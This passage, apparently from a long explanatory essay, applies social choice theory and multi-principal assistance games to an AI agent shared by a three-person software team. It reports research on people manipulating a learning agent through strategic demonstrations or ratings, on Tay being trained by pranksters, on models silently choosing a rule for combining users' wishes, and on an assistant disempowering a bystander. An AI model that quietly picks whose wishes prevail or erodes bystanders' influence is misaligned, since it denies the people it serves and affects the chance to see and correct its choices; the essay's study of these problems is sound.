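They could vote on some questions first and derive the rest. If they start with the two conditions, the agent releases tonight. If they start with the release, it doesn't, and the team then has to decide which condition the agent should treat as unmet. People often disagree about which questions come first. For a shared agent, the order may depend on what the members are relying on. Ben and Chloe have planned their weekends around whether there will be a release, so tonight their expectation about the release matters more than their beliefs about the agent's rules. When the team writes rules for next month, it makes more sense to start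 with the conditions.

Finally, the group could endorse only what has very broad support. With *k* linked questions, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group to agree on each answer always prevents contradictions. The Friday example has three questions, so more than two thirds must agree, which for a team of three means everyone. Nothing in the table has unanimous support, so the agent would have no team view to follow.

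### Averaging probabilities

A yes or no hides how sure someone is. Ana may be nearly certain that Friday is allowed, while Ben only leans that way. In *opinion pooling*, the agent asks for probabilities and averages them:

p = w_A p_A + w_B p_B + w_C p_C

The weights *w* add up to 1, and a member who knows more about the question can have a larger one.

Averaging avoids the contradiction in the table, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the average is 2/3 for each condition and 1/3 for a release. These averages are consistent, because if two conditions each have a 2/3 chance of holding, the chance that both hold can be as low as 1/3.

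The larger difficulty is that the agent itself decides whether to release. If the members think on average that a release is 40% likely, the agent learns what they expect but not whether releasing is a good idea. Pooling is much more useful for facts that don't depend on the agent's choice, such as whether the failing test points to a real bug. Ben knows the code, Chloe knows how the running system fails, and the agent may know less than either.

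### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

If team members disagree about the facts, it is less safe than it seems for the agent to take an action just because they all prefer it.

Suppose the team is considering a new database that will speed up one of two features and slow down the other, but nobody knows which feature will get faster. Ana looks after the first feature and Ben the second, and Chloe isn't affected.

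| | State 1: the first feature speeds up | State 2: the second feature speeds up | Probability of the good state, by their own estimate | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +9 | −11 | 0.8 | +5 |
| Ben | −11 | +9 | 0.8 | +5 |
| Total | **−2** | **−2** | | |

Ana expects to gain 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = 5 points from the switch, and so does Ben. Both want it only because each thinks the other will probably lose. One will gain 9 points and the other will lose 11, so together they will lose 2 points whichever state turns out to be real.

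People can agree on a choice because their opposing wishes and beliefs cancel out. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates it with a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is at least 85% sure of winning, both prefer to fight, even though they want opposite outcomes and their beliefs about who will win contradict each other. The paper concludes that society shouldn't treat their agreement as a justification for the duel, but it doesn't conclude that anyone must stop it.

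An agent with several principals might maximise a weighted sum of their values. The classic argument for such sums is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses whatever has the highest expected value, and that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the group is too. It follows that the group's values must be a weighted sum of the members' values. But the options in the theorem are lotteries with known odds, so although members can want different things, they can't disagree about how likely each outcome is.

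The argument can fail when beliefs differ. An agent that adds up Ana's and Ben's values must reject the switch, even though both of them want it. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and later Mongin, showed that in general a group without a dictator can't combine both its members' beliefs and their values while respecting every unanimous preference. Gilboa and colleagues weaken the unanimity requirement, so that the group must follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities involved. The group's values are then a weighted sum of the members' values, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so Ben's opinion about the test could count for more than Ana's without his weekend counting for more than hers.

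Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a simpler check in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept a unanimous choice only if some single belief could make it attractive to everyone. Ana gains from the switch only if the probability of state 1 is above 0.55, and Ben only if it is below 0.45. No shared belief can satisfy both, so the switch fails. If Ana and Ben swap chores because each prefers the other's, the swap passes, since their tastes differ but neither has to be wrong.

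Mongin (2008) also blames spurious unanimity for impossibility results about linked judgments. The employees who all reject the safety guard are a natural example, because each rejects it for a reason that the other two dispute. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), similar impossibility results for people who can't give exact probabilities have the same cause.

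Members' beliefs can mislead even when they match. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted unanimity rule can conflict with what all the members would prefer if they pooled their private information. Averaging has a similar weakness. Suppose a bug is 10% likely to begin with. Ana sees one warning sign and Ben sees another, and each sign alone raises the chance to 30%. The average is 30%, but if the signs are independent, someone who saw both would put the chance at about 62%. A shared agent that has heard from Ana and Ben separately is well placed to notice this. It should ask why they agree and combine their evidence before combining their estimates.

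### Social choice in AI alignment

Language models already depend on a kind of vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. When people disagree, the scoring model combines their preferences by a rule that perhaps nobody chose.

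Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide deliberately whom to ask, what form the answers should take, and how to combine them. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to improve answers to factual questions because a varied group overlooks less. One of their proposals is to have several people rank the responses to each prompt, then merge the rankings by an explicit rule before training the scoring model. They leave open whether everyone should count equally, since some evaluators have more experience and some may be copying others.

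Later work has found that the standard method implicitly ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would, given unlimited data and complete freedom to score each response separately, as Halpern and colleagues explain. A response ranks high if a randomly chosen person is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. This favours responses that few people mind over responses that some love and others hate. Near-duplicates are again a problem, because a model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble many others.

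A real scoring model can't set each response's score independently, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some such models can therefore score a response above one that every evaluator prefers. They also report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a group that hardly cares from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but that two per person can under certain assumptions. In a team of three, the agent can simply ask each member how much the matter means to them.

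A model that combines its users' wishes also picks a rule for doing so, often without mentioning it. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models the ratings of two users who had to share one of five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the option best for the less satisfied user. If the prompt didn't specify who should choose between these two rules, the models committed to one option in 93% to 98% of cases. If the users kept that decision, the models committed only once in 3,600 responses, and otherwise almost always explained which option each rule would select and asked which rule to use. If the users delegated the decision, the models always committed, though different models favoured different outcomes. All three could apply either rule perfectly when told to.

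A team can keep control of the rule for combining its members' expectations by stating it in one sentence of the agent's instructions. If the team hasn't thought about the rule, the agent will usually make a decision anyway, and the team may never learn that another reasonable rule would have led to a different decision.

### Small teams usually talk

On one view, an agent shared by a small team doesn't need to count votes. Ana, Ben and Chloe probably wouldn't hold a Borda count. Most teams of three would talk, and if that failed, whoever is responsible would decide. The methods of social choice theory suit elections and large groups of evaluators, where people can't all speak to one another and nobody has a special role.

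There are good reasons to talk rather than vote. Talking can produce options that weren't on the ballot. For example, a vote on three fixed actions would never lead to the rule about having someone on call. In a vote, two members with similar habits could also outvote the third every weekend, and a two-to-one majority is weak evidence that the majority is right.

Research on deliberation gives the objection some indirect support. *Deliberation via Matching* (2025) reports that deliberation works best in small groups, and *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) argues that voting is often only the last step of a public decision and shouldn't replace discussion. But both are mainly about decisions by larger populations, not by colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to fitting along a single line,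 an arrangement in which majority voting works well. List and Pettit are more cautious about whether discussion brings views together.

But discussion only works when people are available, and Chloe is in the mountains. Roles help only where the team has assigned them. An agent can also aggregate expectations without a vote, by reading a long chat and reporting that "the team wants to hold". That summary may hide a cycle, a contradiction between majorities, or the silence of the person with the most at stake. The agent could instead report that "Ana wants to release tonight, Ben wants to hold, and Chloe hasn't answered", which is hardly longer and leaves the choice of rule to the team.

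## Assistance games with several principals

An aggregation rule can only combine wishes that the agent knows. On Friday, the agent must infer them from a few team messages and a record of how Ana, Ben and Chloe have handled releases themselves. An assistance game is a formal model in which an agent helps a person whose goals it must learn. A single person and the agent both benefit if the agent learns that person's true goals, but when there are several people, each may do better if the agent learns a slightly false version of their own goals.

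### One person and one agent

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the one-person game. The players are a human and a robot, and play goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a goal for the human. Both players know how likely each goal was, but only the human sees which one came up.
2. In each round, both players see the current situation, choose an action, and see what the other did. In some versions, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), they take turns, so the robot can update its belief about the goal before it acts.
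3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and the human's goal. Then the next round begins.

Each tries to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The robot doesn't have to remember everything the human has done. There is always a best pair of strategies in which it acts only on the current situation and its belief about the goal. (The same uncertainty can give it a reason to let the human stop it, which is the subject of the off-switch game.)

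Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who makes two items of office supplies, after which the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that they care mainly about paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If they make one of each instead, their own work is worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching this way works only if the robot understands that a person with a stronger preference would have made two paperclips.

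According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), several earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the human and the assistant earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Both results concern a single human whose goal is the same as the assistant's.

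### Several people whose payoffs differ

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to N people.

| | One person | N people |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A human and a robot | N humans and a robot |
| Private information | The human knows the goal | Each human knows their own payoffs |
| Order of moves | Both act in every round, or they take turns | In the main version, the humans act first and the robot learns from watching them |
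| A human maximises | The shared reward | Their own payoff |
| The robot maximises | The shared reward | A combination of everyone's payoffs, usually the sum |

The game is no longer fully cooperative because the robot now serves the group while each human still serves themselves (see the two rows on what the players maximise).

Suppose the agent divides its time between tests and new features by copying the average of what Ana and Ben do. Ana spends 40% of her time on tests, and Ben thinks he and the agent should both spend 60%. If Ben works the way he prefers, the agent spends 50%. If he spends 80% on tests while the agent is watching, the agent spends the 60% he wanted. In general, to bring the average of N people to a chosen amount, one person would have to show N times that amount minus the total of what everyone else shows.

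A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), proves that this kind of manipulation is easy to compute for a common family of learning methods, which match the average features of what people do. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues tested the manipulation in a small simulated grid world with two people, one of them strategic. The strategic person did best by behaving honestly when the two valued some of the same things, but gained by misleading the robot when they valued none of the same things. Better learning methods won't remove the problem, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies here too when people care little about the actions they are demonstrating.

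Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how quickly people can exploit such a system. In 2016 it learned from what Twitter users wrote to it, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues point out that the pranksters pulled Tay away from what other users wanted by sending it a very large number of extreme inputs.

People who share an assistant in a team chat face milder temptations. In their work on multi-user language models, Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule for conflicts may favour assertive wording or the roles that appear most often. If Ana learns that writing "urgent" gets results, she has a reason to write it more often, which then gives Ben a reason to do the same.

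### The bandit apprentice game

Lying is cheap for Ana because typing "urgent" has no other consequences for her. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues study a game in which misleading behaviour does have a cost. They call it a bandit game, after the "one-armed bandit", because each option is like the arm of a slot machine, although here everyone already knows what each arm pays them. In the version they use to study lying, the game has four steps:

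1. Each person has a payoff between 0 and 1 for every option, and each person's payoffs add up to 1.
2. Each person gets T turns. On each turn they choose an option and receive their payoff from it. The robot sees the choice but not the payoff.
3. The robot takes the option each person chose most often as that person's vote.
4. The robot carries out the option with the most votes, picking at random if there is a tie, and everyone receives their payoff from that as well.

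Suppose a release can go out on Friday, Saturday or Monday, and each friend handles T releases before the agent handles one. Ana's favourite is Friday and Ben's is Saturday, and both choose honestly. Chloe's payoffs are 0.50 for Monday, 0.45 for Friday and 0.05 for Saturday.

If Chloe is honest, there is a three-way tie, and she can expect (0.50 + 0.45 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.33, from the agent's release. If she pretends to prefer Friday, Friday wins by two votes to one and she gets 0.45. Lying therefore gains her about 0.12. But to make Friday look like her favourite, she has to choose it on most of her own turns, and each false choice loses her 0.05.

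| Turns per person | False choices needed | What they cost her | What she gains from the agent | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | **No** |

The general result is a bound on T. If R is a person's best payoff and Δ is the gap between their best and next-best payoffs, then any strategy that is honest less than a share γ of the time is worse than complete honesty once

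T > R / ((1 − γ) Δ).

For Chloe, with γ = 0.5, this gives 0.50 / (0.5 × 0.05) = 20 turns. The bound is higher than the 5 turns in the table because it holds whatever the other people do.

The example depends on the agent acting only once. If its choice applied to the next 52 weekends, Chloe would gain about 6.1 points by lying, and she would have to handle more than 240 releases herself before she scored higher by being honest.

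Even one turn each helps somewhat. With three people, three options and a plurality vote, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues calculate that a person has a reason to lie for a third of all possible payoffs if their own choice has no consequences. The share falls to a ninth if their own choice counts as much as the robot's. (The earlier paper reports a smaller drop, but a direct calculation agrees with these figures.)

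Even when people choose honestly, the agent may not learn enough from their choices to find the best option for the group. Suppose Ana's payoffs from three options are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but it is nobody's favourite. An agent that sees only favourites will never learn that the middle option is best. This problem doesn't arise with one person, because that person's favourite is also the best choice for the agent.

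Both 2020 papers propose a remedy in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before, so people have to move on to their second and third favourites. Because they would rather have good things early, they reveal their true order of preference. The robot then picks an option by a lottery that favours the ones people chose early, and sometimes it picks at random. The papers prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best total, but this limit loosens as the number of options grows and is weak for small teams. In Ana and Ben's case, the published procedure would pick the compromise only about 30% of the time.

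### When people's own work keeps them honest

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues call a game *collegial* if people earn enough of their rewards through their own work. Person *i* chooses how to work so as to maximise

β × (payoff from their own work) + (expected payoff from what the robot does afterwards).

β measures how much a person's own work matters to them compared with the robot's. When β is zero, their work matters to them only as a signal to the robot, so they may as well send whatever signal suits them. When β is large, they would lose too much of the value of their own work by sending a misleading signal.

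If payoffs are whole numbers no higher than M, the paper proves that everyone does best by working honestly when β is greater than M, whatever the others do and however the robot combines what it sees. When each person takes one action, for example, a dishonest action leaves them worse off because it loses at least 1 point, which counts as β points, and the robot can't give back more than M. If payoffs aren't whole numbers, the threshold is M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best payoff. With payoffs of at most 1 and a gap of 0.05, like Chloe's, β would have to exceed 20.

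A simulation with one person who was always honest and one who was strategic had a similar result. Once β passed 100, the strategic person did best by being honest too, and the total payoff from the robot's actions rose significantly.

The result avoids the impossibility theorem without money, dictators or limits on what people may want. But it assumes that the robot watches people do work they really care about, and that nobody is close to indifferent, because a person who hardly minds which of two options they get loses almost nothing by faking a preference.

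High stakes in people's own work discourage them from teaching the robot as well as from lying to it. The person who made a staple they didn't really want gave up 0.04 points to gain 3.2 points from the robot's work. If their own work counted more than 80 times as much as the robot's, they would make two paperclips and let the robot misjudge their preferences.

A more practical difficulty is that doing the work themselves gives people a reason to be honest about their preferences, and a successful agent takes over that work. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues note that people put less weight on their demonstrations as the robot acts more often. If Ana, Ben and Chloe handle releases themselves for a month and the agent then handles them for years, their choices in that month serve mostly as a signal to the agent.

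A shared agent should give more weight to the sacrifices people make than to what they write. If Ana has stayed up until midnight to get earlier fixes to this customer, that is better evidence of urgency than an exclamation mark in her message. But Chloe may have stayed up less often only because she has children to put to bed, so the agent shouldn't treat hours worked as a measure of how much someone cares.

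People who rate a language model's responses for training have much less at stake in each rating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each want to pull the finished model towards their own preferences. A single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, one rater disagrees with all the others and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that no rater, including this one, cares about.

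They also prove that, in the worst case, a method that never rewards lying can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average payoff for *k* raters, or a third for a team of three. Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median on every feature, and then chooses cautiously because the estimates may be wrong. Under some further assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each rater gives more ratings. The result approaches the best possible only if the number of raters grows too, so the guarantee suits a large pool of raters better than a team of three.

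### Principals who also disagree about the world

Ana and Chloe may disagree about what will happen as well as what they want. Suppose Ana thinks a release with one minor failing test will run without trouble 80% of the time, and Chloe thinks 20%. An agent that serves both could use a compromise forecast and fixed weights for their payoffs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that both principals may prefer a different policy.

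In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet on the cake's colour.

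No agent with fixed weights would follow that policy. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives the whole cake to Bob, and if it is above 2/3, the robot gives it all to Alice. In between, it splits the cake. The colour can affect its choice only by breaking a tie at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, and even then either Alice or Bob has an expected payoff of at most 20.

Critch and Russell derive a rule that does allow the bet. They look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning those that nobody could improve for one principal without making things worse for another, where each principal judges by their own beliefs. For Ana and Chloe, the argument has four steps:

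1. The agent can choose between policies at random, so it can reach any average of the results it could otherwise achieve. It follows from the geometry of such averages that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum, w_A E_A[U_A] + w_C E_C[U_C]. Here U is a person's payoff, and E is its average according to that person's own beliefs.
2. Each average has one part for every observation *o* that the agent might make. Ana's part is w_A P_A(o) E_A[U_A | o], where P_A(o) is the probability she gave to that observation.
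3. The agent acts after it has seen *o*, so it can choose the best action for each observation separately.
4. It should therefore choose the action that maximises

w_A P_A(o) E_A[U_A | o] + w_C P_C(o) E_C[U_C | o].

After each observation, the agent in effect multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what was observed.

Say Ana and Chloe start with weights of 0.5 each, and a release runs without trouble. Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and Chloe's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1. If both keep their forecasts and a second release also runs without trouble, the products are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06.

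This looks like Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on evidence, but the weights determine how much each person's wishes count, as well as their forecasts. If Ana and Chloe now want the agent to work on different projects, it will choose Chloe's only if that project is worth at least 16 times as much to her as Ana's is to Ana, even if the projects have nothing to do with failing tests.

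When the principals have the same beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation, so the weights never change. Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is therefore a special case of this rule.

### What the shifting weights reward

On Friday, Ana predicts that the agent will release the fix, and Ben predicts that the agent will hold it. If the agent releases the fix, the rule gives Ana no credit for being right.

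The probabilities in the rule are P(o | do(a)), the chance of what the agent observes given the actions it takes. Ana and Ben therefore gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted what happens after a release, such as whether customers report errors. Their predictions about the agent's own actions don't count. This is sensible because otherwise the agent would give Ana more influence by acting as she predicted, which would make it more likely to act as she predicts next time.

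The weight-shifting rule tests only some parts of a member's model of the agent. Suppose Ben thinks the agent can undo a failed release 90% of the time, and Chloe thinks it can do so half the time. They disagree about what happens when the agent tries, so the next attempt will shift their weights. But if Chloe thinks the agent never releases software at weekends, the rule never tests her belief, because it is about which actions the agent will choose.

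Critch and Russell assume that the principals all know the agent's policy, agreed on it before the agent started, and know one another's beliefs. The three friends fail the first condition because they expect different policies from the agent. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of their models the agent should follow, or how much weight to give someone with a mistaken one. Chloe may have accepted equal weights because she thought no weekend release was possible. If so, she misjudged from the start what the arrangement was worth to her, and calling it Pareto-optimal doesn't help her.

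The agent could meet the condition by explaining its policy before anyone agrees to the weights. Some members would then find that they had disagreed only about the agent's rules, and the rest could negotiate over what they want and what they think will happen. Critch and Russell recognise that people won't always have the knowledge their theorem requires, and they leave for later work the problem of helping people acquire that knowledge or doing without it.

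### After the bet is settled

Alice and Bob are both happy with their bet before they see the cake. Once they see it, the loser has nothing, and the robot continues to favour the winner.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests this on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes the agent never slips. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes it slips on 20% of its steps. When the ice wasn't slippery, the agent walked towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight steps without a slip. Those eight steps multiply the odds in favour of the first principal by (1 / 0.8)⁸, or about 6.

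On slippery ice, the agent slipped on its first step. The first principal had given a slip there zero probability, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. A team member who is completely certain about anything could lose all their weight in the same way.

Desai and colleagues also asked how much reward the losing principal still expected at each point. On ice that wasn't slippery, the second principal remained hopeful until the agent turned, when their expected reward dropped sharply. On slippery ice, the first principal knew after one step that the agent would never go to goal 1. They concede that people in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

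In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of this work, Critch (2017) replies that principals must accept shifting weights or miss out on agreements that both would have preferred at the start. This is correct by the paper's definition, but the reason is weaker than it sounds because the bet is a case of spurious unanimity. The split cake is worth 40 points in total, while the whole cake is worth only 30 to whoever gets it.

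Chloe would also complain that she agreed to be outvoted if her forecasts were poor, but has lost influence over her own weekends. Two successful releases are weak evidence, and even a poor forecaster has to answer the phone when the system fails. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper objected that people often prefer a fair result to an unfair Pareto-optimal one. The reviewer also doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work.

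The rule can reward people for reporting false beliefs, although another reviewer thought it would at least discourage this because accurate forecasts earn influence. In the cake example, suppose Alice tells the robot that red and green are equally likely, when she is really 90% sure of red. If the cake is red, her weight is still far above Bob's and she gets all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight isn't quite high enough for him to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. Alice's true expected payoff rises from 27 to 29. Bob's falls to 18 by his own beliefs, which is less than he would get from always splitting the cake.

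Critch lists honest reporting among the open problems. Under other rules for combining beliefs, people gain by overstating their own. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) describes a public investment decision in which people typically report more extreme beliefs than they hold, so the group looks polarised even if it isn't.

The theorem also assumes that the principals have already learned what they can from each other's opinions. Critch suggests that a principal who still has private information might trade it for more weight, but in a team of three it would be simpler to share it.

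Most teams do better with separate weights for beliefs and for wishes, as the rule by Gilboa and colleagues allows. They give up some bets that their members would have accepted, but they probably avoid later quarrels about those bets.

### Should the agent add up payoffs at all?

Most of these models end by adding up payoffs, so the agent must be able to compare one person's points with another's. The bandit game does this by making everyone's payoffs add up to 1. That sounds neutral, but it can change the result. Here are the values that Ana, Ben and Chloe gave the three Friday options, added up with equal weights:

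| Action | Values as first given | Rescaled so that each person's values add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release tonight | 13 | 0.88 |
| Hold until the test passes | **16** | 1.01 |
| Wait until Monday | 15 | **1.11** |

Rescaling makes the agent wait. Ben gave 18 points in total, with some to every option, while Chloe gave nearly all of her 12 to waiting. After rescaling, each of her points counts for more than each of his, so Ben loses influence because he finds several outcomes acceptable. If the agent sets everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1, holding wins again. Nothing about the three people determines which method is correct, so the team should at least know which one the agent uses.

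As with surprise, maximising the sum of payoffs can leave the same person worse off every week, while maximising the lowest payoff gives a lot of power to whoever is unhappiest. One compromise is to maximise the sum but guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. Critch's list of open problems suggests setting this minimum at whatever a person could get without the shared agent. Pareto-optimality doesn't guarantee such a minimum, because a policy that ignores one principal completely can still be Pareto-optimal.

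People the agent doesn't consider at all may do even worse. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds full of movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next. In 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the set-up, the bystander's actions mattered less than with a comparison assistant that wasn't trying to help the user. The paper's everyday example is a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so colleagues can't find one. The assistant in the experiment had no reason to consider the bystander. An agent that learns only from the people who message it could treat Chloe the same way while she is in the mountains.

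*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that a robot should maximise a combined measure of people's power, roughly how well they could pursue many possible goals, instead of trying to learn their actual goals. Nobody could then gain by exaggerating a goal. But the robot would still need a way to combine several people's power, and it would ignore the most useful thing Ana could tell it, that she has promised the fix by Saturday morning.

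A sum of payoffs also has no natural way to represent authority. Even if Chloe's payoff gets a larger weight because she is responsible for the running system, Ana and Ben can still outweigh her if they want a release enough. Someone whose approval is required for a release should be able to block it however strongly others want it. If the team has agreed to release nothing unless someone who can undo it is on call, the agent should first rule out every option that breaks this agreement, then compare payoffs among the rest.

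## Telling members that they expect different things

Even when an agent can't satisfy everyone, it can prevent much of the damage by telling people early enough. Suppose the fix is nearly finished on Thursday, and the agent can already see that a minor test will fail. It plans to release the fix once Ben has repaired the test, probably around noon on Saturday. It has worked out from earlier messages what Ana, Ben and Chloe each expect.

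### Four disclosures

The agent could tell the team four different things:

| What it discloses | Example | What members can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What it will do | "I'll release the fix when the test passes, probably at noon on Saturday." | Ana warns her customer. Chloe packs her laptop or finds someone to cover for her. |
| Why | "I don't release with a failing test, but I do release at weekends." | Ana stops treating March as a precedent. Chloe stops relying on a rule that doesn't exist. |
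| That members disagree | "You don't all expect the same thing from me this weekend." | Each has a reason to ask, but nobody can replan yet. |
| Who expects what | "Ana has promised the fix by Saturday morning, Ben plans to repair the test on Saturday, and Chloe expects no release before Monday." | Ben repairs the test on Friday. |

Ana can replan as soon as she hears what the agent will do. Chloe needs to know the reason as well, or she will make the same mistake before her next trip. Ben predicted the agent's plan correctly, so hearing the plan and the reason wouldn't change his weekend. But if he learns about Ana's promise, he can repair the test on Friday. Ana then keeps her promise and Ben has Saturday free, although Chloe still needs cover.

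Telling people only that they disagree is most useful when the agent hasn't decided what to do, or can't share the details. In a small team, though, this hides less than it seems to. If the agent says that one member expects a release on Friday night and two don't, Ana, who expects it, knows what both of the others think. Ben can't tell whether that member is Ana or Chloe, but he could probably guess.

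### Why one announcement does more than two private messages

The agent could send the same message to each member separately or post it once in the team chat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with an example in which Betty tells Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. She can email them separately or together. Both men learn the same fact either way, but each learns that the other has been told only if she emails them together.

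A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it. It is *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement can therefore be informative even if everyone already knows the fact announced. In a puzzle from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), several people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and nobody can see their own face. Suppose two people are messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which everyone can already see, and then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy people wipe their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy person then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other messy person would have seen no sauce and wiped their face at the first ring. Both therefore realize they are messy and wipe their faces at the second ring. They could not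 have worked this out without the announcement.

This matters to a team when two people must prepare for the same action. Suppose that on another weekend, with Chloe at home, the agent wants to release a risky update at eight on Saturday morning. Ben has to be ready to undo it, and Chloe has to watch the running system. If either is missing, the agent cancels the release, and whoever got up has wasted a morning. In these invented payoffs, Ben's comes first:

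| | Chloe gets up | Chloe stays in bed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben gets up** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ben stays in bed** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Staying in bed is worth 3 to Ben whatever Chloe does. Getting up is worth 4 times the probability that she gets up too, so he should do it only if that probability is above 3/4.

The agent first tells each of them privately, without mentioning that it has told the other. Ben thinks there is a 70% chance that Chloe has heard. Even if Chloe were certain to get up once told, getting up would be worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to Ben, so he stays in bed. Chloe reasons the same way, so neither turns up, even though both know the plan and would prefer the release to go ahead.

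It doesn't help if the agent adds only to Ben's message that it has told Chloe. She is still only 70% sure that Ben has heard, so she stays in bed. If Ben realizes this, he stays in bed too.

If the agent instead posts the plan in the team chat and both reply there that they will come, each may be 95% sure that the other will. Getting up is then worth 3.8, so they both do it. The replies are important because, even with common knowledge of the plan, each would be right to stay in bed if they expected the other to. Posting the plan also doesn't make it common knowledge if Chloe hasn't read the message, even if everyone has access to the chat.

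People seem to understand this intuitively. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to make hot dog buns, which was a good idea only if a butcher made hot dogs that day. About 10% took the risk when they had learned the day's price privately, and just under half did when they also knew something about what the butcher had heard. According to *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), more people took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to everyone than in either of the other conditions.

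In one study from *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants watched videos of two security guards who saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each hidden behind a bookshelf. When the guards could see each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that the guards could have beliefs about each other's beliefs 18 levels deep. When the guards were hidden, 17.5% still agreed, although nobody should have. Some people who get a private message will wrongly assume that everyone else knows too, so the agent should say who has received it.

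Philosophers disagree about whether even public events produce common knowledge in the strict sense, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, argue that an event can be public without it. Ben only needs to be more than 75% sure that Chloe will get up, which doesn't require common knowledge in this sense.

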